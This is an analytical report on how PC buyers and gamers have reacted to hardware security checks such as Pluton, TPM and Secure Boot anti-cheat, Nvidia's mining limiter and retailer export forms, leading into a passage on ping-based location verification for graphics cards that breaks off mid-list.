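In July 2022, Garrett tried and failed to start Linux from a USB stick on a ThinkPad Z13. Neowin's *Lenovo ThinkPad Ryzen 6000 laptops with Microsoft Pluton refuse to run Linux* linked the problem to Pluton. But Lenovo shipped the Z13 with Pluton turned off, so Pluton is very unlikely to have been the cause.

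The actual cause was a Secure Boot setting. Most major versions of Linux start with a small program called a shim, which Microsoft signs so that PCs will accept it. PCs check the signature against a certificate that Microsoft uses for other companies' software, separate from the one it uses for Windows. The Z13 didn't trust that certificate by default.

Lenovo attributed the setting to Microsoft, which began requiring it in 2022 on Secured-core PCs, a category of Windows machines with extra protection. Owners could start Linux with Secure Boot still on by changing one option in the BIOS. OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads* showed the same option on an X1 Yoga, a ThinkPad with an Intel processor. Intel's processors didn't have Pluton at the time, which is further evidence that the two disputes were separate.

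Garrett thought the new default had "no security benefit" and made it harder for people to run the system they wanted, according to OMG! Linux's *Lenovo's New AMD ThinkPads Only Boot Windows by Default*. The first claim goes slightly too far, because the certificate covers startup software from many companies, and a flaw in any of it could help an attacker. A PC that only runs Windows is therefore a bit safer without it. But the change inconvenienced Linux users, many of whom didn't know why their new laptop wouldn't start.

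The feared general lockout hasn't happened. In its December 2025 guidance *UEFI Secure Boot*, the US National Security Agency described the default settings on most devices as fairly open to mainstream operating systems.

The old certificate expired in June 2026, but the Linux distributor Debian (2026) expected existing PCs to keep starting. Microsoft replaced it with two certificates, one for startup programs such as Linux's shim and one for the firmware on add-in hardware. A PC can now trust a graphics card's firmware without also trusting Linux, which removes one obstacle for a PC maker that wants to exclude Linux by default.

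### Where is Pluton now?

Microsoft lists Pluton in the following processors. The Intel series are mainly for laptops, so many desktop gaming PCs with Intel processors don't have Pluton.

| Chip maker | Processors with Pluton | How the chip maker provides it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000; Ryzen AI | A security processor inside the main chip |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V; Core Ultra Series 3; Core Series 3 | Intel's Partner Security Engine, separate from the main processor cores |
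| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3; Snapdragon X | Secure programs on Qualcomm's own security processor |

Pluton may be off even in a PC that has one of these processors. Microsoft requires it to be on by default only in Copilot+ PCs, the laptops it certifies as able to run certain AI features without the internet. On other Windows 11 PCs, the manufacturer decides whether to turn it on. Pluton is only one way to meet Windows 11's TPM requirement.

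Even on a Copilot+ PC, the manufacturer can use a separate TPM and use Pluton for other jobs. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that programs would be able to store keys in Pluton on such PCs. Sakib wrote that manufacturers could also let customers choose between Pluton and another TPM in the BIOS.

PC makers that refused Pluton risked losing the Copilot+ label. According to heise online, every chip maker wanted to benefit from Microsoft's marketing of these laptops and hoped that the end of Windows 10 support would increase sales. Intel joined in 2024. Dell now sells Copilot+ laptops too, so if Microsoft enforces its rule, Dell ships some PCs with Pluton switched on. Dell may have decided that the technology had improved, but keeping the label would have been a good enough reason to accept it.

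Some people still object to Pluton. In one of only two comments on Sakib's article, a reader called it a way for Microsoft to load signed malware onto PCs. But there is little sign of an organized campaign like the one against the Pentium III serial number, and Pluton's arrival on more PCs seems to have attracted less attention than its first announcement did.

### Did the makers refuse on behalf of their customers?

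PC makers probably didn't resist Pluton because of consumer objections, or at least none of them said so. Dell's 2022 explanation was about its own security design, and Intel's was about a product it already sold. AMD came closest to speaking for consumers when it said that it respected user choice, but it included Pluton in its processors, with an option to turn it off.

Chip makers had the first chance to refuse Pluton. Intel left it out, so Dell and its customers had no decision to make. AMD included it, so PC makers could choose the default setting. Lenovo turned it off and Acer turned it on, but owners could change either setting. A manufacturer can therefore withhold a feature from millions of people who have no opinion about it, or sell it to people who would rather not have it.

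The shares of ThinkPad owners who turned Pluton on and of TravelMate owners who turned it off would be better evidence of what customers wanted, but neither Lenovo nor Acer seems to have published them. Both shares were probably small, because few people change a BIOS setting for a feature they have never heard of.

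## How have PC gamers reacted to attestation and to locks on their hardware?

PC gamers have mostly complied with attestation in online games, though many complained that it was hard to get working. They have been more welcoming of restrictions that mainly hurt people they already dislike, such as cheaters and cryptocurrency miners. It is hard to tell how many would choose attestation if it were optional, because some of the biggest shooters won't run on a PC that fails the check.

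### Why game companies check players' PCs

Cheats for shooters typically aim the gun automatically or show opponents through walls. One cheater can ruin a match for everybody in it, so even a small number matters. If 1% of players cheated, about 47% of 64-player matches would have at least one cheater.

Game companies run anti-cheat programs on players' PCs, but the cheater controls the PC. A cheat that starts before Windows can hide from an anti-cheat program that starts later. Secure Boot makes this harder by blocking unsigned startup software. In *Secure Boot Information for Battlefield 6*, EA_Leeuw, a community manager at Battlefield publisher EA, gave this as a reason for requiring Secure Boot.

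A cheat can also make Windows report that Secure Boot is on when it is off. Attestation is harder to fool if the game company verifies the TPM's signature where the cheater can't interfere, so some companies do this on a server.

The TPM probably helps with bans too. A banned cheater can open a new account, so companies also ban the hardware. Software can disguise many of the serial numbers that identify a PC, but the TPM's permanent key is much harder to fake. Digital Trends called this the most practical use of the TPM in the shooter Valorant, but said it was speculating. Valorant's maker, Riot Games, hadn't explained how it used the TPM.

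### Riot's Vanguard

Riot was early to require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. In 2021, Windows 11 testers found that Valorant's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, wouldn't let them play without both, according to Sims in *Valorant's anti-cheat system requires TPM 2.0 and secure boot on Windows 11*. The complaints were mostly forum posts about an error code. Riot applied the rule only to Windows 11, which officially required the same features, so players could avoid it by staying on Windows 10.

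Players who did get the error had to fix it themselves. Riot Games' *Troubleshooting the VAN 9001, VAN 9003, or VAN 9090 Error* links to instructions from PC and motherboard makers and warns players to use them at their own risk. Someone who had never opened a firmware menu might well find that warning alarming.

The TPM rule has since spread to Riot's League of Legends, which has a much broader audience. The game runs on old and cheap PCs, but on Windows it now needs TPM 2.0 (Kicevski, 2026, *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*). For some players, the TPM may be the only requirement their PC fails.

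Many players also complained that Vanguard started with Windows and kept running when they weren't playing. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) reported that by October 2026, Riot was offering to load Vanguard only when needed on PCs that run a recent version of Windows 11 and meet six security checks. Players can therefore accept stricter checks in exchange for less intrusive software. The share of eligible players who take this offer would be good evidence of whether they mind the checks or the constantly running software more, but Riot doesn't seem to have published it.

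Hardware bans can also hurt innocent people. In October 2026, a Valorant player claimed to have inherited a ban by buying a used processor, though Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story (Litchfield, 2026, *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*). The claim is at least technically plausible, because many processors have a built-in TPM, and a ban tied to that TPM would follow the processor to its next owner. Buyers of used graphics cards would face the same risk if a company could ban a card by its permanent identity.

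### Battlefield 6

EA announced in August 2025 that Battlefield 6 would require Secure Boot on PCs. The game's Epic Games Store page also lists TPM 2.0 and support for two Windows protections that isolate sensitive parts of the system. A year later, EA had not enforced those two protections.

*Battlefield 6 Secure Boot Requirement Blocks Players After Beta, DICE/EA Respond* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that many players couldn't start the game's public beta that month because of Secure Boot. The game's technical director conceded that this "sucks." Other players complained that cheaters were getting in anyway, and Gameranx reported that they blamed Secure Boot for being ineffective. EA said it had already blocked over 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with the anti-cheat program, and that players had reported more than 100,000 suspected cheaters in two days (OpenCritic's *Battlefield 6 Dev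 Says "It Sucks" Some People Can't Play*).

The setup problem shrank quickly during the *Battlefield 6* beta. EA_Leeuw reported that the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. If the same people played throughout, four in five of those who started without it turned it on. But players who gave up may have dropped out of the count, which would also raise the share. To thank players who turned it on, EA gave them a decal for their in-game tanks.

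About a month after the October launch, 1.5% of PC players still couldn't turn on Secure Boot. That is 15,000 out of every million players, all of whom had presumably wanted to play.

The game succeeded despite the requirement. EA announced that it sold more than seven million copies in its first three days. That figure includes consoles, where players didn't have to change any settings, but nearly 750,000 people played it at once on Steam, which is mostly a PC store. These numbers don't measure how many more copies EA would have sold without the requirement.

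EA was slower to enforce the TPM rule. Some motherboard makers hadn't implemented the TPM properly, so EA at first let in PCs that failed the check. Cheat makers exploited this by faking a compliant TPM, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026). EA worked with the manufacturers on fixes, warned affected players for several weeks and began strict enforcement on August 28, 2026.

By then, 98.76% of players already met the requirements. EA said that most of the other 1.24% were faking compliance or had some connection with cheating or bots. If that is right, the innocent people the new rule would lock out made up less than 0.62% of players. EA counted only current players, so the figure leaves out anyone who had already quit.

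### Did Battlefield's checks reduce cheating?

EA publishes an estimate of the share of matches that a cheater spoiled. EA explained in February 2026 that the estimate includes both suspected and confirmed cheaters and uses evidence such as player reports.

| Period | Matches affected by a cheater |
|---|---|
| Week after launch, October 2025 | About 2% |
| Late December 2025 | 3.1% |
| May 11, 2026 | 5.6% |
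| May 19, 2026 | 3.1% |
| End of May 2026 | 5.5% |
| End of June 2026 | 6.6% |

The estimated share of matches affected by cheaters more than tripled while Secure Boot was compulsory. If cheaters turn up at random, a player's chance of at least one affected match in ten would have risen from about 18% to about 49%.

The checks may still have been useful. EA turned on several new defenses on May 12, and the rate fell by 44% in about a week. Cheat makers then switched to faking TPM compliance, which EA was still tolerating, and the rate rose again. EA accepted some further increase in June to give honest players time to update their PCs.

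Some of the increase may also have been an error. EA found in August that reports against highly skilled players, particularly tank crews and helicopter pilots, had inflated the estimate, and it changed the method to filter out those reports. It announced this change in the same update as strict TPM enforcement, so comparing the old figures with later ones would mix the effects of the two changes.

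EA also doesn't run the same game without Secure Boot, so its figures can't separate the effect of Secure Boot from everything else EA was doing. Windows Central's *Successful disruption of the cheater community* used the figures from the first month, which was a good one, to conclude that dealing with Secure Boot had been worth it.

### Call of Duty: Black Ops 7

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, went further than EA. It tested its TPM and Secure Boot checks in Black Ops 6 in August 2025, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Using a TPM to bolster anti-cheat measures in gaming*, and required both features in the October beta of Black Ops 7. It planned to add remote attestation through Microsoft's servers when the full game came out on November 14.

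In Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), Activision explained that a cheat could fake a check made on the player's own PC, which made remote attestation stricter than the local checks in other games. Critics of Palladium had warned about something close to remote attestation in 2003.

Most complaints were again likely to be about setup, which Activision clearly expected to be difficult. It wrote guides for the ten motherboard brands its players used most, and recommended reading them on a phone because players would have to leave Windows to change the settings. Some motherboard makers were still finishing the firmware updates that remote attestation needed, so players with those boards could do everything correctly and still have to wait for an update.

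Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of matches in the beta were free of cheaters, and that Activision typically detected a cheater in under three matches. But the beta came before remote attestation, so these results can't be evidence that attestation works. Activision was also testing new machine learning systems to detect cheats during the beta.

Activision doesn't seem to have published sales figures for Black Ops 7, but by most accounts its launch was much weaker than Battlefield 6's. The two games had similar PC requirements, so players were probably responding to the games themselves and not to the TPM requirement.

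### Kernel access and Linux

Two of the most common objections to modern anti-cheat aren't really about attestation. The first is that the programs run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can see and change almost anything on the PC. A flaw in one could give an attacker the same access, and a conflict with Windows can cause crashes. In September 2026, a preview update to Windows reportedly crashed Battlefield 6 and other games with anti-cheat programs (TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026)).

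EA replied in *Raising the Bar* (2026) that it can't detect some cheats without this access. It added that its program runs only while a protected game is running, and removes itself when the player uninstalls the last such game. TechSpot judged in 2025 that most players had come to accept kernel-level anti-cheat, although it remained contentious. That is one outlet's impression, but it fits the player numbers.

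The second objection is that these games exclude Linux. Battlefield 6 and Black Ops 7 effectively require Windows, so they don't run on the standard Linux-based software of Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld gaming PC. Valve's Steam Machine, a living room PC that went on sale in June 2026 from $1,049, can't run Battlefield, Call of Duty or Valorant either. In *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, Homola (2026) called anti-cheat the best wall anyone has ever built around Windows and noted that game studios had built it for Microsoft.

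A TPM doesn't require Windows, and attestation may bring some Linux players back. In October 2026, Epic Games announced a new Linux version of Easy Anti-Cheat, which many other companies use in their games. Garrett (2026), in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, described a design that uses remote attestation to check that Secure Boot is on and that the PC uses approved keys. With this design, someone running an ordinary version of Linux could presumably play.

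This would satisfy people who want to play games on Linux much better than it would satisfy Stallman, because somebody who had modified the Linux kernel and signed it with their own key would still be locked out. Many Linux users value the freedom to do that, even if few exercise it.

Microsoft is making such checks easier to add. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* reported in November 2026 that Windows will assess a PC's security settings and let apps such as Battle.net, the launcher for Call of Duty and other games, see the result. Microsoft doesn't plan a broad release until 2027.

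### Do players accept attestation, or do they have no choice?

The timing suggests that the requirements changed players' behavior rather than their opinions. EA says that over 4.8 million players turned on Secure Boot in the year after the company began requiring it. Their PCs must have already supported it, but they either didn't know about it or didn't care.

Still, players could have played something else, while some people have no other way to do their banking. Changing a setting is free and usually quick, so players' compliance shows only that they wanted the game more than they minded the check. EA's figures don't distinguish a player who strongly dislikes cheaters from one who resents the whole arrangement.

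Reviews don't help much in measuring gamers' reactions. Battlefield 6 is rated 4.5 on the Epic Games Store, but the people rating it are players, so the rating probably leaves out those who couldn't start the game.

The best evidence that players see a benefit comes from games where the stricter option is voluntary. Counter-Strike 2 players can use the official matchmaking, which has no kernel-level anti-cheat, or FACEIT, a separate service that requires it. Many serious players choose FACEIT, partly because they expect fewer cheaters there. They may also like its other features, and kernel access isn't the same as attestation. Still, at least some gamers will give up some control of their PC for a fairer match.

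The 2026 game ROB RUN could provide a more direct test because it requires TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot only on its premium servers (Patskan, 2026, *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide*). If its developer published how many eligible players use each kind of server and how long they wait for a match, researchers could estimate how much players value the check.

EA is also considering whether to enforce the two remaining Windows protections only for suspicious players, in ranked matches or in tournaments. Competitive players have the most to gain from strict checks, so this would put more of the burden on those who benefit than a rule for everyone would.

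I think most players probably tolerate attestation because it causes them little trouble and lets them play a game they want. A smaller group actively wants it. Both groups benefit from the check, but a location check on graphics cards wouldn't make anyone's game fairer, so players may have less reason to accept it.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia deliberately halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and parts of the gaming press applauded. Cards were scarce, and miners were buying many of them. Miners earned new coins by calculating hashes as fast as possible, and Nvidia's latest cards were much better at this than the previous generation, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060*.

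On February 18, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver, the software that lets the operating system use the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) opened with "We are gamers, through and through" and presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers.

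Nvidia also had a commercial interest. In the same announcement, it introduced a separate range of cards for miners, called CMP. These couldn't display graphics, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers. AnandTech calculated in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that the fastest CMP card did 39% less mining per watt than the RTX 3080 gaming card, and thought it would make financial sense only at around $600. Nvidia may still have been right that the limiter would help gamers.

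TechPowerUp, a site for PC enthusiasts, greeted news of the RTX 3060's limiter with "finally!" The gaming site MeinMMO ran the headline *Nvidia makes the RTX 3060 worse, but that's good for you*. These are only two editors' reactions, but gamers had reason to agree, because the limiter didn't slow down games and was meant to remove rival buyers.

Nvidia also said that it would not limit cards it had already sold (PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*), so somebody who had bought an RTX 3080 for both gaming and mining could continue to do both. A limiter on older cards would probably have annoyed those customers a great deal, and Nvidia might have had legal trouble too.

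### Miners beat the limiter

Miners reacted very differently, because the limiter cost them money. Within weeks of the launch, some claimed to have defeated it, according to TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. That early claim was doubtful, because the demonstration may have involved a different cryptocurrency, which the limiter didn't cover.

A lock that depends on the manufacturer's software can fail if the manufacturer makes a mistake in releasing that software. In mid-March, Nvidia accidentally released a driver containing internal development code that removed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter on some PCs. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia admitted the mistake and later restored the limiter in a new driver. But anyone who had already downloaded the faulty driver could keep it.

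Nvidia extended the limiter to new versions of several faster cards in May 2021. Miners recovered part of the lost speed that year, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored all of it. The limiter had lasted about 15 months, a fairly long time given how much money miners could make by beating it.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter lost its main purpose. The following month, users reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied it. Gamers hadn't campaigned for its removal, and most had probably never noticed it on their own card.

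This evasion isn't good evidence of what gamers thought, because the demand for ways around the limiter came from people who wanted to mine, though a few of them were also gamers. It is also hard to tell whether the limiter helped gamers. Cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021, and prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable, which would have happened with or without a limiter.

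The mining limiter is a partly encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to restrict gaming cards. Nvidia could tell gamers that they would get more cards if miners got fewer. It could make a similar argument about smugglers, since every smuggled card is one fewer for American shops. However, gamers would also have to accept a feature that checks on them, whereas the mining limiter never reported anything about its owner.

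### Micro Center's declaration

In autumn 2026, Micro Center began requiring a no-export declaration from RTX 5090 buyers. The requirement became public through the Reddit user Krothic. A manager at the store in Tustin, California, told Krothic that the procedure was about two days old.

The store scanned Krothic's driver's license. Buyers must also give their name, home address, phone number and email address, according to 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), a Chinese report on the form. If someone else will use the card, the buyer must identify that person and state where the card will be installed and what it is for. The form includes the words "NO EXPORT - NO EXCEPTIONS," which Morales (2026) also quoted in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*.

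It is unclear whether a buyer may later sell the card to somebody in the US. *RTX 5090 Buyer Asked To Sign A Resale Loyalty Pledge* (Kotzer, 2026) describes the form as a promise not to resell the card or even give it away. TechSpot described a narrower promise not to resell or transfer the PC in a way that sends it out of the country. Under either reading, the buyer has little control over a thief or over what a second owner does years later.

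Krothic "had no problem" with Micro Center's form but found it interesting. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* found that some people approved because they hoped it would stop scalpers, who buy scarce cards to resell at a profit. Others thought it was annoying or pointless. One commenter claimed that a manager had demanded photographs to prove that they played games. Two others claimed that Micro Center had refused to sell them a 5090 because they had bought one before.

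These accounts come from one Reddit discussion, and the stories about refusals and photographs are unconfirmed. Micro Center hadn't commented when the Chinese report appeared. The discussion attracted people who shop there, so people who heard about the form and went elsewhere may be missing from it. There is no sign so far of a petition, a formal complaint or an organized boycott.

The buyers' circumstances make them more likely to accept. A 5090 on its own usually cost more than $7,000 by then, and ready-built PCs were often cheaper. Somebody who has finally found a 5090 in stock is unlikely to abandon the purchase because of a form. People also show identification in American shops to buy much cheaper things, such as cold medicine and beer.

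Some gamers liked the form because they expected it to hurt scalpers, who compete with them for scarce cards. Their approval resembles the reaction to the mining limiter and had little to do with export control. If cards became plentiful again, these gamers would lose that reason to support the form.

Micro Center's form doesn't include the card's serial number, according to the Chinese report. Customs officers who found a smuggled 5090 couldn't trace it to a buyer with the form alone. Adding the number would make the form more useful against smugglers, but it would also create a record linking a named person to a particular card. The reactions so far don't show how buyers would feel about that.

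## Do buyers act on these objections, and could they switch?

Many people who say they value privacy will give some of it up for a small reward. How many do so depends heavily on the default and on whether they notice the choice. Buyers who objected to the serial number in Intel's processors in 1999 had an easy alternative in AMD's, which ran the same software and had no serial number. Graphics card buyers have fewer options, because Nvidia ships about nine in ten desktop cards and its main rivals are also American companies that a US law could cover.

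### What people accept in exchange for privacy

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. In one experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, but almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose between two stores, one of which asked more sensitive questions. They tended to pick the cheaper store even if its questions were more sensitive, and they showed no preference when the prices were equal. The equal-price result is harder to explain away, because those shoppers could have chosen more privacy without paying more.

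Acquisti, John and Loewenstein ran a more careful test at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh for *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave 349 women shoppers a gift card for filling in a survey. Most were offered a choice between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that would let the researchers link their names to what they bought. The researchers presented this choice in four ways.

| How the researchers presented the choice | Ended up with the anonymous card |
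|---|---|
| Gave her the anonymous card, then offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Let her choose, describing the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Let her choose, describing the identified card first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the identified card, then offered a swap | 9.7% |

About half of the women who started with privacy refused to give it up for $2, but fewer than one in ten of those who started without it would pay $2 to get it. Each group had only 60 to 83 people, and the order in which the cards were described may have made no real difference, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too big to be chance. The shoppers also seem to have understood the cards, since 95.7% of a separate group took the anonymous card when it was the one worth $12.

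The other well-known experiment involved thousands of MIT students signing up for a digital wallet. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, which first appeared in 2017, found that a small incentive, a pizza, sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences about surveillance. MIT students are better placed than most people to understand what a digital wallet reveals, so a lack of technical knowledge probably isn't the main reason for these choices.

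### Does accepting a small reward show indifference?

Cofone argues that people often don't know who will receive their data or what harm might follow years later, whereas a discount is certain and immediate. They may therefore take the discount and still care about privacy.

The usual rival explanation is temptation, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Cofone tested the two explanations against each other in an online experiment. People who expect to give in to temptation should value a way to commit in advance, such as locking away their cigarettes, while people who are unsure about the risk should prefer to keep the option of changing their mind. Participants preferred flexibility, which supports the uncertainty explanation.

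The MIT results slightly weaken Cofone's case for having regulators require more transparency. Athey and colleagues found that giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't make them any more likely to follow their own stated preferences. But people can't learn from a sign-up notice what a company will do with their data in five years, so the students may have remained uncertain about the later uses that mattered most to them.

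Some people also prefer not to know whether a choice will expose their data. Svirsky (2025) offered participants a choice between a 50 cent bonus and no bonus, and told them that one of the options would give away their Facebook profile. They could find out which one with a single free click. Most (56%) didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private. Yet when people could see the trade-off, they were willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to keep it private. A location check that Nvidia mentioned only in its license terms would be like the hidden version of this choice, and printing it on the box would make it more like the open version.

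The studies reviewed by Acquisti and colleagues fit this too. In a 2011 experiment, online shoppers paid moderately more to buy from stores with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made the difference prominent. This may be why the shoppers choosing between two equally priced stores showed no preference.

People also distinguish between kinds of data and between recipients. Bairathi estimated from a retailer's loyalty program records that customers wanted $0.52 in return for a mobile phone number, and the price differed sharply between types of data. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, participants were less willing to share psychological test results, or wanted more in return, in conditions that signaled that the recipient could profit by passing them on. Graphics card owners might similarly tolerate a location report that stayed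 with Nvidia but object if Nvidia could sell it.

So we can't infer from these experiments that buyers don't care, or from a survey that they would refuse to buy. Surveys predict sales less well than the experiments do, because a purchase forces people to weigh privacy against everything else they want from the product.

### How much do defaults matter?

The gift card experiment was partly a test of defaults. Swapping cards took a few seconds and both bins were within reach, but most people kept the card they had. The same habit would have left most Pentium III serial numbers hidden once Intel's utility was installed, whatever their owners thought of the feature.

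Apple ran something like this experiment on a much larger scale in 2021, when it made apps ask iPhone owners for permission before letting advertisers follow them from one app to another. Previously, advertisers could do this unless the owner found a setting to stop them. Analytics companies' estimates of how many people refused vary, but most are above half. Apple reversed the default and made everybody notice the question at the same time, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Refusing was also free, so the estimates show what people prefer when privacy costs nothing, but not what they would pay for it.

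The gift card results also suggest that people would mind losing privacy on a graphics card they already own more than buying a new one without that privacy. Nvidia avoided this problem with its mining limiter by not applying it to cards it had already sold. But a default only helps the owner if there is a setting to change, and an export check probably wouldn't have one.

### Is there any evidence about hardware?

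None of these experiments concerned graphics cards, or any device that its maker could track or disable after the sale. The review by Acquisti and colleagues also includes the closest in subject, a 2006 study of how much money people in the European Union would accept to reveal their mobile phone's location. The amount varied significantly between countries. But a phone's location shows where its owner sleeps, works and worships. A desktop graphics card mostly stays in one room, so a rough check of which country it is in would reveal much less.

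The best real-world comparison is probably the Xbox One. In June 2013, Microsoft said that the console would have to connect to the internet once every 24 hours to keep playing games, and announced limits on reselling and lending discs. Sony promised that the PlayStation 4 would have neither restriction. Microsoft abandoned both plans less than two weeks after announcing them, months before the Xbox One went on sale.

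This shows that gamers can object loudly to a regular check when it threatens something they paid for, and that a company can back down very quickly if its closest rival offers the same thing without the check. It doesn't show how many sales the company would have lost by keeping the check. The PlayStation 4 far outsold the Xbox One, but it was also $100 cheaper at launch, and much of the anger was about second-hand games.

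A choice experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could offer card buyers two models that differed in price, speed, memory and whether the card reported its location, and vary which model was the default. They would need to describe a remote lock separately, because someone might accept location reporting for a $20 discount but refuse a remote lock at any plausible discount. Ideally, some participants would receive the card they chose, since people answer more carefully when the choice is real.

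### What could buyers switch to before?

AMD was a fairly good alternative to Intel in 1999. Its processors ran the same Windows programs but needed a different motherboard, so the natural time to switch was when buying a new PC. AMD was weaker in 3D games until August 1999, when it released the Athlon, which matched or beat the Pentium III in most tests. AMD won many customers with the Athlon, but the chip's speed and price explain this much better than Intel's serial number does. A lack of alternatives therefore doesn't explain the boycott's small effect on Intel's sales.

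The alternatives to Windows 11 were less convenient and didn't avoid security hardware. A Windows PC switched to Linux still had a TPM, although its owner could leave it unused. Macs had the Secure Enclave, Apple's own root of trust, built into their processors. Switching let buyers escape Microsoft's rules, but anyone who objected to all hardware that could attest had almost no new mainstream computer to buy.

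### Who sells graphics cards now?

Companies shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). Nvidia had about 89% of that market, AMD about 9% and Intel about 2%, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. Nvidia's share is larger than Intel's share of PC processors in early 1999, which was 79%.

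The earlier shares in the table come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. AMD's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is calculated from the change that followed.

| Quarter | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 84% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 92% | 7% |
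| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 94% | 5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 90% | About 8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 89% | 9% |

AMD's share fell by two thirds in a year and then partly recovered, so market shares do change. But TechPowerUp thought a severe shortage of Nvidia cards might explain much of AMD's recent gain, in which case the gain reflects what shops had in stock more than what buyers wanted.

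AMD might struggle to make enough cards if many Nvidia customers switched in protest. If one in ten had switched in the third quarter, AMD would have needed about a million extra cards, and it shipped about a million in total that quarter. Memory was expensive and scarce, so AMD couldn't easily have doubled its output.

The shortage also protects Nvidia. If there are more buyers than cards, a gamer who refuses to buy a GeForce leaves it for the next person, and Nvidia's sales stay the same.

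As in 1999, a small boycott would be hard to see in the figures. Peddie (2026) reports in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* that shipments fell by 9.9% in the third quarter, when they normally rise by 13.6%. That is about 2.9 million fewer cards than the usual rise would have produced. Peddie attributes the shortfall to high prices and to gamers who had bought early to avoid them. A boycott by 2% of Nvidia's customers would have been about 200,000 cards, and a change in memory prices can shift shipments by much more than that.

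Switching brands also helps only if the check is Nvidia's own policy. If a US law required it, AMD and Intel would have to comply too, and the three companies' rounded shares add up to 100%, so buyers have almost no other options. Chinese companies such as Moore Threads and Lisuan make gaming cards, but these are hard to find outside China and much slower than Nvidia's best. Lisuan compared the card it presented in 2025 with the RTX 4060, a mid-range Nvidia model from 2023.

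Buyers could also choose a less powerful card. If the law covered only cards fast enough to need an export license for China, a gamer could avoid it by buying an RTX 5080, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a 5090. AMD's RX 9070 XT, also with 16 gigabytes, would fall below the limit too. Most gamers would be happy with either, though people who want a 5090 usually want it because nothing else is as fast.

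Buying a used card would be the simplest way to avoid a new hardware feature, because manufacturers can't add one to cards they have already sold. Many millions of these cards exist, and gamers can also keep the one they have. Peddie notes that mainstream buyers upgrade only when the improvement justifies the cost, so some objectors might postpone an upgrade without announcing a boycott. Relying on older cards works for several years but not forever. Nvidia stopped tuning its drivers for new games on the GTX 10 series in October 2025, about nine years after those cards came out. Smugglers would want older cards for the same reason as objectors, which would raise the price of a used 4090.

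### Does Nvidia's software keep people from leaving?

Gamers can leave Nvidia much more easily than AI users can. Games reach the graphics card through shared standards such as Microsoft's DirectX, so a player who replaces an Nvidia GeForce with an AMD Radeon keeps every game they own. They would lose DLSS, Nvidia's technology that draws a game at low resolution and uses AI to fill in the detail. AMD and Intel have their own versions, but fewer games support them. That is a disadvantage, though a gamer who strongly objected to a location check could live with it.

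AI programmers have spent nearly two decades building on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics processors. AMD's alternative is called ROCm. How hard it is to switch depends on what the buyer does with the card. Someone who runs a popular open model at home can often use a program that already supports AMD. A researcher who trains models may depend on custom code written for CUDA, which would have to be converted and tested, and might then run more slowly. For that researcher, accepting a location check would probably be less work than switching.

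## What would location verification on a gaming card involve?

The most practical method would be to time the card's response to a server at a known location. A fast response can show that the card isn't in China, but a slow response or none at all is weak evidence of where it is. Home PCs would often respond slowly or not at all, and most of the alarms from a check on gaming cards would probably be false. Nvidia already offers location checks for its data center chips, but it doesn't appear to offer attestation on GeForce cards.

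### How the timing works

A ping-based check relies on the limited speed of signals. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a quick reply can't have come from far away.

1. A server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the card a random number and starts a clock.
2. The card signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
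4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

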